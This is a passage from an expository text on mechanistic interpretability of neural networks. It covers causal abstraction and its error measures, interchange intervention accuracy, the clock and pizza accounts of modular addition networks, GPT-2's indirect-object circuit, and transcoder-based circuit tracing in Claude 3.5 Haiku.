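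An account is exact only for a particular alignment map and set of interventions. Geiger, Wu and colleagues think perfect matches are unlikely in networks trained on complex tasks. Even the hand-built network stops matching the three-gate circuit if we allow decimals as inputs. Given (1, 0, 0.001, 0), the network outputs "different", but the correct output is "same" because the two numbers in each pair differ.

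More detail helps here. The output y is positive only when the larger of a and b is more than 199 times the smaller, so we can predict every answer by keeping the two distances and replacing the third gate with this rule. The new account also predicts the right answer when we set h₁ and h₂ to 5. It has the same number of variables as the circuit, but B₁ and B₂ are now distances instead of yes-or-no values. For binary inputs, both accounts are exact, so the extra detail doesn't change the answer.

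## Approximate abstraction and the meaning of error

The three-gate circuit matches the hand-built network exactly when every input is 0 or 1, but can give the wrong answer when the inputs are decimals. Most high-level accounts of trained networks are right in some cases and wrong in others. To say how good such an account is, we need to measure its error, and there are several ways to do this.

### Approximation with and without abstraction

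*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) defines two relations that people often call by the same name. One holds between models that have the same variables but different mechanisms, such as a network and a copy with rounded weights. The copy approximates the network to within α if their predictions differ by at most α under every intervention.

Approximate abstraction holds between a detailed model and one with different variables, usually fewer, so we have to translate before we can compare. In the notation used for exact transformations, with inputs counted as interventions, the error of an account H of a network L after intervention i is

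e(i) = d(τ(Run(Lᵢ)), Run(H_ω(i)))

where d is some measure of the distance between high-level states. H is an approximate abstraction of L to within α if e(i) is at most α for every allowed intervention. When α is zero, the abstraction is exact. When τ changes nothing, we are back to ordinary approximation.

Beckers and colleagues show that an approximate abstraction isn't always an exact abstraction with a small error added. Suppose that X₁ determines X₂, which determines X₃, and that an account merges X₁ and X₃ into one variable. The merged variable both causes X₂ and depends on it, so if the account keeps these variables and has no loops, no correction to its rules can make it match the original exactly.

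If each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, we can instead always alter the low-level mechanisms so that the account is exactly true of the altered model. The account is then an idealization in Norton's sense, because it describes a different system. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the altered system is close to the real one.

Translating a lower-level description into a higher-level one can also magnify errors. The numbers 19.9 and 20.1 differ by 0.2, but rounding each down to a multiple of ten gives 10 and 20. A chain of exact transformations is still exact, but a small error in describing a network's activations can become a large error in a higher-level account.

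### Worst-case and average error

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give an example in which one model adds whole numbers and a coarser one rounds each number down to a multiple of ten before adding. For 23 + 35, the coarser model gives 50, which is right because 58 also rounds down to 50. For 27 + 35, it gives 50 again, but the sum is 62, which rounds down to 60.

The coarser model is wrong by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more. If all last digits are equally likely, this happens 45% of the time, so the average error is 4.5 and the worst is 10. We can't learn from either figure that the error is always 0 or 10, or that it depends on whether the last digits carry. Adding a variable for the carry would make the model exact.

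The worst-case definition above is appropriate when a single failure could be serious, but the worst case may be one that nobody cares about. Beckers and colleagues point out that we could set a room's average temperature to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, though no ordinary heater does this. They therefore also define an error that weights each low-level way of carrying out a high-level intervention by its probability. Another of their measures is the probability that the error exceeds a chosen size.

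Among later papers, *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) takes the largest error over sets of high-level variables, while *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) combines errors over a range of environments and interventions. Researchers can't try every intervention on a large network, so the largest error they find may be smaller than the true maximum.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

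The usual score for neural networks is an average. To calculate interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), researchers choose a set D of pairs, each with a base input b and a source input s. For each pair, they carry out an interchange intervention on the network and the matching one on the account. Then

IIA = (number of pairs in D for which the two answers agree) / |D|

The agreement scores for the trained hierarchical-equality networks were of this kind. If b and s are always the same input, the intervention changes nothing, so IIA only measures how often the network and the account give the same answers without an intervention.

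Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat IIA as one of many measures of graded faithfulness. Each measure combines a way of comparing two outcomes, a probability for each intervention, and a statistic that summarizes the results. They leave the choice of measure to the user, who might need a perfectly faithful account for inputs that affect safety but tolerate errors on other inputs.

A high IIA can also come from an account that specifies very little. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. An account whose only intermediate variable is the final sum scored perfectly at every layer, because the swaps transferred everything that the answer depended on. But in the first four layers, the researchers could find each of the three numbers separately, which suggests that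 the network hadn't begun to add them.

### The hand-built network with larger numbers

The hand-built network shows how much a score can depend on the choice of inputs. For the input (1, 0, 300, 0), the differences within the two pairs are a = 1 and b = 300. The output, r(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)), is 299 − 297.99 = 1.01, so the network's answer is "different", while the circuit's is "same" because neither pair matches. Their answers differ whenever both differences are nonzero and the larger is more than 199 times the smaller.

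The table shows how often they agree on several sets of inputs.

| Inputs | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 only | 100% |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 199 | 100% |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, chosen at random | 99.5% |
| (1, 0, n, 0), for every n from 1 to 1,000 | 19.9% |
| (1, 0, n, 0), for every n from 200 to 1,000 | 0% |

The network and the circuit are the same in every row, but the account is exact on the first two sets, approximate on the third, and useless on the last. Interchange interventions wouldn't change the 99.5%, because overwriting h₃ and h₄ with their values from another random input only replaces one random difference with another.

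Even 99.5% is only slightly better than the 99.3% an account would score by always predicting "same". Random numbers between 0 and 1,000 rarely match, so "same" is nearly always the right answer. A fairer test would include many inputs in which exactly one pair matches.

The worst-case error has the opposite fault. If we count a wrong answer as an error of 1, the worst-case error is 0 for numbers up to 199 and jumps to 1 once we allow 200, even though hardly any inputs fail.

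### Two accounts that score 90%

Suppose we test two accounts on ten kinds of input, with 100 tests of each kind. One account makes 10 mistakes on each kind. The other fails all 100 tests of one kind and makes no mistakes on the rest. Both score 90%, and both have the same worst-case error, since each is wrong on at least one test.

They aren't equally useful. We know when to trust the account that fails on a single kind of input, and where to look for what is missing. But if that kind makes up half the inputs in a new setting, that account's score falls to 50%, while the other account still scores 90%.

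Errors that look scattered may also follow a pattern that nobody has checked for. To find such patterns, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, connect two inputs if swapping activations between them gives the predicted answer in both directions. They then search for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected, and compare it with the remaining inputs.

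In one test, researchers trained GPT-2 small to answer "true" if p and q are both true or if s is true, where p, q and s are simple facts about the input. They deliberately started with an account that had only one variable, the final answer. At one location in the model, this account's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was about 0.78. The inputs fell into two groups, and swaps usually succeeded within each group but often failed between them. In the larger group, p and q were mostly not both true, so the answer depended only on s. In the other group, p and q were mostly both true.

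A location that carried only s would give a similar score. The swap would fail when s is false in the source and p and q are both true in exactly one of the two inputs. If each fact is true half the time, this happens in about 19% of pairs, giving an IIA of 0.81. When Li and colleagues added "p and q are both true" to the account as a separate variable, they found a location that matched it almost perfectly.

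The method discards inputs that the network answers wrongly, so it can't explain errors like those that Zhang and colleagues studied in GPT-2. The pattern is also easier to recognize in a task with three simple facts than in ordinary text.

### Four responses to error

A poor alignment map may cause a low score, as it did for the trained hierarchical-equality networks before the researchers learned a rotation. If a better map doesn't remove the errors, a researcher can add detail at the same level, change the high-level variables, narrow the claim, or move to a lower level.

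Adding detail means keeping the existing variables and adding a missing one or correcting a rule. The best evidence for adding detail is that the addition removes errors on fresh inputs, causes few new ones, and does better than random additions of the same size. The 63 parts that Zhang and colleagues restored to their circuit passed this test. The old variables should also still matter, as in the rounding example, where we need both the carry and the multiples of ten.

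Changing the variables is necessary when two states have the same high-level values but different effects. In the hand-built network, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 300, 0) both give B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 0, yet the network outputs "same" for one and "different" for the other. No rule for combining B₁ and B₂ can give the correct output for both. Once we know the two differences, B₁ and B₂ provide no further information, which is a good reason to replace them rather than add to them.

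*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) describes a way to keep a coarse variable when one of its values covers cases with different effects. If two cheap plans lead to different rates of accepted claims, "the effect of a cheap plan" has no single value. But we can treat "cheap" as a mixture of the two plans and predict the average effect. This requires knowing how common each plan is, and it doesn't predict the effect in an individual case.

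Narrowing the claim is reasonable when we can identify in advance which inputs produce errors. For example, we might claim that the circuit matches the network for whole numbers from 0 to 199. Claiming that it matches the network wherever it gives the same answer would be uninformative, because that is true of any account. To guard against this, Li and colleagues train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. If it succeeds, the boundary between the groups is probably more than an accident of the inputs they tested.

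A claim restricted to fewer inputs also explains less of the network's behaviour. Pîslar and colleagues found that in the middle layers of their adding network, no account with a partial sum as its intermediate variable fitted every input. They therefore combined accounts, using different ones for different inputs and leaving some inputs without any intermediate variable. When they required a higher IIA, the combination explained fewer inputs, but at every level of IIA it explained more than a single account did.

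Descending a level means describing the network's activations and weights. This is the best response if the errors remain scattered however we sort the inputs, and each new variable fixes only a few of them. But failing to find suitable variables is weak evidence that none exist, as the low scores before the rotation showed. We may also need to descend to answer a different question. The circuit doesn't explain why the network's output is 1.01 rather than 0.01, even when its answer is right. We can also descend for only some inputs, using the circuit for whole numbers up to 199 and the network's arithmetic for larger ones.

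### Degrees of equivalence

Under the exact definition, abstraction either holds or doesn't, whereas IIA measures the degree to which it holds. Researchers often convert that degree into a yes-or-no answer by choosing a cutoff, such as the 90% success rate in the study of 30 networks that told odd numbers from even ones. A stricter cutoff might have required more units.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) consider the related question of whether two networks follow the same algorithm. They define two algorithms as equivalent if exactly the same networks can implement both, and as approximately equivalent if every implementation of one is within a distance ε of some implementation of the other.

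Approximate equivalence is easier to satisfy than exact equivalence, but it is not always transitive. If A is exactly equivalent to B, and B to C, then A is exactly equivalent to C. But if A is within ε of B, and B is within ε of C, we know only that A is within 2ε of C. We can therefore sort networks into separate groups whose members follow exactly the same algorithm, but groups whose members follow nearly the same algorithm may overlap.

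To compare networks in practice, Sun and Toneva make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour. They then check whether a variant's activations are more similar to those of its own original or to those of the other network. The score is 0 if its own original is always closer, and 1 if its own original is closer only half the time, in which case the comparison doesn't distinguish the two networks.

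The test used networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks for each algorithm. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two count to detect duplicates. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group but 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. If the 0.43 average includes comparisons of each algorithm with itself, the average between different sorting algorithms is lower.

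A strict yes-or-no test would show only that the six algorithms differ. The graded score also indicates that two ways of sorting are more similar to each other than either is to counting. Because the score measures the similarity of activations, it doesn't identify which inputs would reveal a difference.

Yes-or-no claims about neural networks are still useful if they specify the inputs they cover, as the claim about whole numbers from 0 to 199 does.

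## Modular addition described at several levels

Small networks that do modular addition are a good case for comparing kinds of description, because researchers can run them on every possible input and have explained them in several ways since 2023. A modular sum is the remainder after dividing the ordinary sum by a fixed number p, so 3 + 5 gives 1 when p is 7.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo p = 113. It had four attention heads and an MLP layer of 512 units, and its training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it gave correct answers only for those pairs. After roughly 10,000 passes through the training data, it learned to add the others, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

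### The trigonometric algorithm

According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network places the numbers on circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle, and combines those of a and b using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. It then gives each possible answer c the score

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

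where the sum runs over a few frequencies and αₖ is the weight of each. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p, so every cosine equals 1.

The table shows the scores for 3 + 5 when p is 7, using two frequencies with weights of 1.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
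| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Either frequency alone gives the right answer the highest score, but using both increases its lead over the runners-up from 0.38 to 1.60. The lead from a single frequency is much smaller when p is 113. With frequency 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, barely less than the right answer, but with frequency 35 it scores −0.99.

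The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four more networks, trained from different random starts, each used three or four frequencies, which varied between networks. The general formula describes all five networks, but the frequencies listed above are specific to the first.

### Fit to the task and fit to the network

Nanda and colleagues tested the account by removing or replacing parts of the network and measuring the loss, which is lower when the network gives the right answer a higher probability. A loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ means the right answer gets a probability of about 99.99998%. Giving all 113 possible answers the same probability would produce a loss of 4.73.

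| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 MLP units with trigonometric formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove all other frequencies from the scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the scores with the five-cosine formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the five frequencies' directions from the MLP activations | 5.27 |

The last row is strong evidence that the network depends on the five frequencies, since it does worse than guessing without them. The loss hardly changes when formulas replace most of the units, which suggests that the formulas approximate those units well.

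In the third and fourth rows, removing everything that the account leaves out made the network better at addition. This improvement shows that the account is incomplete, though it may seem to show the opposite. If the formula matched the network's scores perfectly, substituting it would leave the loss unchanged, but the loss fell fivefold. The formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores, and the other 5% is a residual that slightly harms performance.

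An account can be judged by its fit to the task, meaning how well its answers match the correct ones, or by its fit to the network, meaning how well it matches what the network does. Deleting the residual improves the fit to the task, but the altered network no longer exactly matches the original. Loss and accuracy measure fit to the task. Even an unchanged loss can't establish fit to the network, because loss is an average that many different sets of scores could produce.

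The two kinds of fit differed most during training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the trigonometric circuit was forming, but the network still failed on most unseen pairs. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five frequencies, performance on those pairs began to improve well before that of the full network. At that stage, an account based on the trigonometric algorithm alone would have predicted right answers where the network gave wrong ones. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to "noise" from answers the network had memorised. Traces of memorisation may also explain some of the residual in the finished network, but the loss figures can't confirm this.

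### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock because it adds angles as a clock hand does. This requires the network to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, which attention heads can do. Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers with fixed attention, in which the heads always give both numbers the same weight. They set p to 59.

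They argued that a network with fixed attention averages the two points instead. The average lies inside the circle, and its direction indicates the answer, much as a direction from the centre of a pizza picks out a slice. The resulting scores are

score(c) = Σ αₖ |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The new factor is the distance of the average from the centre. For p = 7, frequencies 1 and 2, and weights of 1, the clock formula gives the right answer a score of 2 for both 3 + 5 and 4 + 4. The pizza formula also gives 2 for 4 + 4, but only 0.85 for 3 + 5, because 3 and 5 are at different points on each circle. A single circle gives no information about the sum when the two points are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the average is the same for a sum of 8 as for a sum of 10. Networks reduce this problem by using several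 circles.

Both formulas usually give the right answer, so accuracy does little to distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues instead compared each formula's scores with the network's. When the fixed-attention network kept only one of its main circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores and the clock formula explained 75%.

For networks with fixed attention, the pizza account replaced the clock abstraction rather than refining it. Its formula only multiplies each clock term by a factor, but that factor comes from a different intermediate variable. If we swapped the intermediate variable between a run on 3 + 5 and a run on 4 + 4, nothing would change in a pure clock network, because the angle of the sum is the same, but the scores would change in a pure pizza network, because the averages lie at different distances from the centre.

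### How the MLP layer works

Zhong and colleagues found out what the MLP layer produces by running it on every input, which left open how its units produce it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained this step for the fixed-attention networks. Each unit has a phase φ, an angle that determines which sums activate it most, and it adds to the scores a wave with a phase of 2φ. If many units share a frequency and their phases are spread evenly around the circle, their total contribution approximates an integral over a full turn:

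∫ r(cos(πk(a + b)/p + φ)) cos(2πkc/p + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Again, r replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit supplies one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. When a + b and c are both zero, the exact area is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced units would give an estimate of 0.785, sixteen would give 0.693, and thirty-two 0.673.

The main network that Yip and colleagues studied had 512 units, mostly divided among four frequencies. Its phases were not perfectly even, and the integral approximates the real layer with an average error of 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. The integral would be exact for an infinitely wide layer with evenly spread phases. In Norton's terms, such a layer is an idealization. Yip and colleagues also used the weights to prove limits on the error without trying every input, but these were much looser, at 48% to 70%. They took the gap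 as a sign that they did not fully understand why the approximation is so good.

This work describes the network at a lower level than the pizza account, which specifies what the MLP layer computes. The integral shows how the layer's units compute it together. The pizza formula stays the same.

Yip and colleagues then found an error in the pizza formula. Across the whole network's scores, the clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the pizza formula only 86%, even though fixed attention prevents the heads from multiplying the inputs as the clock algorithm requires. The explanation is that most units also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. This adds a term that is largest where the pizza factor is zero. If u is πk(a − b)/p, the combined factor has the form

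|cos u| − β cos 2u

for some positive β. With β = 0.4, for example, the factor stays between 0.40 and 0.71 instead of ranging from 0 to 1. The scores then depend much less on the difference between a and b, so they resemble a clock's. When Yip and colleagues isolated the part of the scores that comes from taking absolute values, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 85%.

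The extra term refined the pizza account, because it reduced the error while keeping the average point as the intermediate variable.

Zhong and colleagues had also noticed circles of doubled frequency, but thought they mattered little to the final predictions. Their network was right 99.7% of the time with only its main circles. This accuracy measures fit to the task, so it could easily miss an effect on the scores. The two teams trained separate networks, so the doubled frequencies may also have been weaker in Zhong and colleagues' network.

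The integral account doesn't fit every network equally well. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them the main frequency of every unit's input weights matched that of its output weights, as the account requires. In most of the others, only a few units were exceptions.

### One abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that clock networks, pizza networks and ordinary networks without attention all follow an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

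This doesn't work directly when p is prime, because p has no smaller factors to divide by. The paper proposes that each frequency narrows the answer down to an "approximate coset", a group of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle. In the table for 3 + 5, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, and frequency 2 gives them to 1, 4 and 5, so only 1 is in both groups. The number of frequencies needed grows roughly with the logarithm of p, and the networks in the paper followed this pattern.

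This higher-level account leaves out whether a network adds angles or averages points, so it can be true of both kinds of network without contradicting either description. The paper compares the account to breadth-first search, a graph-exploration procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures.

The evidence supports part of the claim better than the whole. In networks without attention, the researchers replaced the units in up to four layers with fitted sine waves, and accuracy stayed at 100%. This supports the claim that sine waves are enough for the task, but it doesn't show that the network combines them as the remainder theorem would suggest. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that any unit that follows a sine wave satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets. More specific evidence comes from networks trained with a modulus of 66 instead of a prime,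 which tended to use frequencies that divide the numbers into exact groups, as the ordinary remainder theorem does.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued that clock and pizza networks are nearly the same at the lower level as well. They took two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one of each kind, and examined the totals that units of a single frequency receive before negative values become zero. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in these totals. Across all pairs of inputs, the totals formed a flat disc, as the pizza account predicts, rather than the circle that the clock account predicts. They concluded that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice."

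If they are right, the pizza account replaces the clock account even for ordinary transformers, and the clock formula remains useful only for describing the scores. Their evidence on the first layer is strong, but variance explained doesn't measure how much the output depends on the unexplained part. Zhong and colleagues had also compared how the scores responded to small changes in each input. The responses had an average similarity of 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network, a difference that the discs alone don't explain.

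But networks that received the two numbers side by side, rather than added together, learned a doughnut-shaped surface that needs four dimensions. The disc is a flattened version of this surface, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues place both in one family.

### Results from 2026

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, asked how units that each follow a single frequency combine to produce a reliable answer. They studied a network without attention that had 512 units and p = 23. Like Yip and colleagues, they found that each unit's output phase is twice its input phase. They describe the result as a majority vote, in which evenly spread phases cancel most of the noise from individual units.

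The cancellation is incomplete, and the units together approximate what He and colleagues call a "flawed indicator function". A perfect indicator would give every wrong answer the same score and the right answer a higher one. In the theoretical analysis, each unit squares its total input. Multiplying out the square shows that the scores have a peak at a + b, but also unwanted peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 with p = 7 and all three frequencies, the right answer scores 2.5 (on a suitable scale), the wrong answers 6 and 3 score 0.75, and the other wrong answers score −1.

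The majority vote is a lower-level explanation of how the cosine terms arise. The extra peaks refine the formula for the scores so that it fits the network more closely, but they don't improve its fit to the task because the predicted answer stays the same.

Changing the variables can also simplify the description of a network that multiplies modulo a prime p. Earlier work had suggested that such networks need waves of every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this complexity comes from putting the numbers in the wrong order. When p is 7, the powers 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which include every number from 1 to 6. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 3⁵, which leaves 5. If we arrange the numbers by exponent, we can describe the network with a few frequencies, without adding any detail about the weights.

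The trigonometric account also applies to at least one very different kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network trained on pictures of sums combines periodic features using similar trigonometric identities.

The same may not be true of every network that can do the task. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes research by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that can answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model apparently uses one base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, rather than a separate mechanism for each cycle. A clock with twelve positions would predict the right month but poorly describe how this model computes it.

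## Features and circuits in language models

Unlike a modular addition network, a language model has far too many possible inputs for researchers to test them all. Their accounts of language models are also less complete, and most score well below 100% on some test. An account may score low because it leaves out detail, uses the wrong variables, or was meant to explain something other than what the test measures.

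### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the 26-head circuit that Zhang and colleagues later tested on GPT-2's errors. They proposed that GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Anna and Tom by finding the names, ruling out the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. They measured performance by the logit difference, the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, which averaged 3.56 in the whole model. When they replaced the activations of heads outside the circuit with averages, the circuit kept 87% of this difference.

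A circuit can perform much like the model in ordinary runs but respond very differently to interventions, and this gap was more serious than the missing 13%. Three heads copy the right name to the output, but when the researchers disabled all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently. For some sets, the resulting logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart.

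The three-step account still made a useful prediction. If the model rules out repeated names, repeating the right name should make it favor the wrong one more often. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence repeating the right name, GPT-2 ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated the wrong name.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that the 87% score depends heavily on the ablation method. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections between components, the typical score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Scores fell when they replaced activations with those from another prompt rather than with averages, or when they ablated heads at every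 word.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives a score of 89%, while dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Miller and colleagues found a large spread of this kind in the real circuit, so its average is good partly because logit differences that are too large on some prompts offset ones that are too small on others.

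Some of these differences arise because different ablations remove different information. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character. Swapping in its activation from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same, but setting it to zero destroys the information. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit when it is zeroed but not when its activation is swapped, even though the program is known. Similarly, replacing activations in GPT-2 with their averages preserves the information that the model should output some name, while setting them to zero removes it. An explanation of why the model chose "Anna" rather than "Tom" may therefore fail a test that uses zeros without being wrong.

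The same caution applies to figures for the model's accuracy. GPT-2 gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' prompts, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The later figure may be lower because it requires the right name to be more probable than every other word, not only the wrong name.

### How to build a replacement model

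Attention heads are large components that do many unrelated jobs. Much recent work therefore uses features learned from a model's activations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed one such method at Anthropic and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method has five steps.

1. **Train the features.** A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of an MLP layer from the layer's input instead of reconstructing the activations it receives. Its training rewards accurate predictions and penalises using many features at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
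2. **Replace the MLP layers.** The researchers remove the original MLP outputs and put the transcoder's predictions in their place. They leave the attention heads as they were. The result is the replacement model.
3. **Correct it for one prompt.** The replacement model makes mistakes, so the researchers run the original on a chosen prompt, record what the features miss at each layer and word, and add it back as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the others. This gives a local replacement model.
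4. **Draw the attribution graph.** Its nodes are the prompt's words, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of an edge from a feature is the feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. The edges into a feature add up to its total input.
5. **Prune the graph.** An algorithm removes nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. It typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

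The researchers then group similar features by hand and test the graph with interventions on the original model. For example, Haiku completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The 18-layer model gave the same answer, and in its graph, features for "Digital" excite features for writing a D, which help to produce the whole abbreviation. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed those for its initial, as expected from the graph.

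Without error terms, the largest replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence. This excludes easy cases, so the 50% isn't an average over ordinary text. It also excludes the original's mistakes, so we can't tell whether the replacement would reproduce them.

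With error terms, the match is perfect on the chosen prompt because the researchers have added back whatever was missing. If y is an MLP layer's output, the activations of the features are aᵢ, and their directions are dᵢ, then

y = Σ aᵢdᵢ + e

where e is the error term. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* describes an earlier method that handles the residual of a sparse autoencoder in the same way.

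The error term stays fixed when researchers change something else, even though the part of the network it stands for might change. Suppose a layer computes 2u + ½u² and the features capture only 2u. When u is 2, the layer's output is 6, the features supply 4, and the error term is 2. If an intervention lowers u to 1, the real output falls to 2.5, but the local replacement gives 2 + 2 = 4. Ameisen and colleagues compare their method to approximating a function near a single point.

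### How much the features leave out

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active at each token. For Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 active features. These errors accumulate from layer to layer, so their effect on the output can be larger than expected from either figure.

Ameisen and colleagues also trace influence backwards through the graph until it reaches a word of the prompt or an error term. In one example, the 18-layer model completed "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". About 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's words and 39% from error terms. Nothing leads into an error term, so the graph can't explain that 39%.

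Completeness is a more generous score that gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs come mostly from features. The table shows how completeness changed when the researchers pruned another abbreviation's graph to different sizes.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

Restoring nodes is a clear case of refinement, because the features keep their meanings and each added node accounts for a little more. But restoring every node would still leave the error terms.

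The residual also contains information that the model uses. When someone asked Haiku, in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the words of the request. Whatever the model used to interpret the request was in the part of the activations that the features had missed.

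Other omissions don't appear as error, so a graph may be accurate about everything it includes and still omit the step we most want to explain. For example, Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, and the graph traces its answer, "B," to a feature that was active on the correct option. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depends on the attention patterns, which the method freezes.

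The labels that people give to features can also introduce error. Labels are easy to check for addition, because researchers can test a feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, Haiku uses one pathway for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit. Researchers first thought that one feature detected sums ending in 5. The feature does promote those sums, but it responds only to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, not to other pairs whose sums end in 5, such as 7 + 8.

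Interventions supported the two pathways, but not every detail of them. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and taken the ones digit from 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91.

### Larger dictionaries

If dictionaries, or sets of features, were converging on the network's own features as they grew, we would expect every measure of fit to improve, but Ameisen and colleagues' results are mixed.

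| Measure | Effect of a larger dictionary |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the original's next token | Better |
| Reconstruction error | Lower |
| Automated ratings of how interpretable the features are | Better |
| Direction of an intervention's effects in later layers | Slightly worse |
| Size of those effects | Worse |
| How many contexts a feature covers | Fewer |

The first three rows suggest convergence, though the researchers also trained larger dictionaries for longer, which may account for some of the improvement. The next two rows compare interventions on the original model with the same interventions on the local replacement. One layer later, the effects had similar directions (about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match), but the differences grew with each further layer. The researchers suspect that errors in the size of the effects arise partly because the local replacement doesn't recalculate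 how the model rescales its activations. If so, better features alone wouldn't remove these errors.

The last row describes feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found features that were active on some of them, but none that was active on all twelve. Features became more specific as the dictionary grew.

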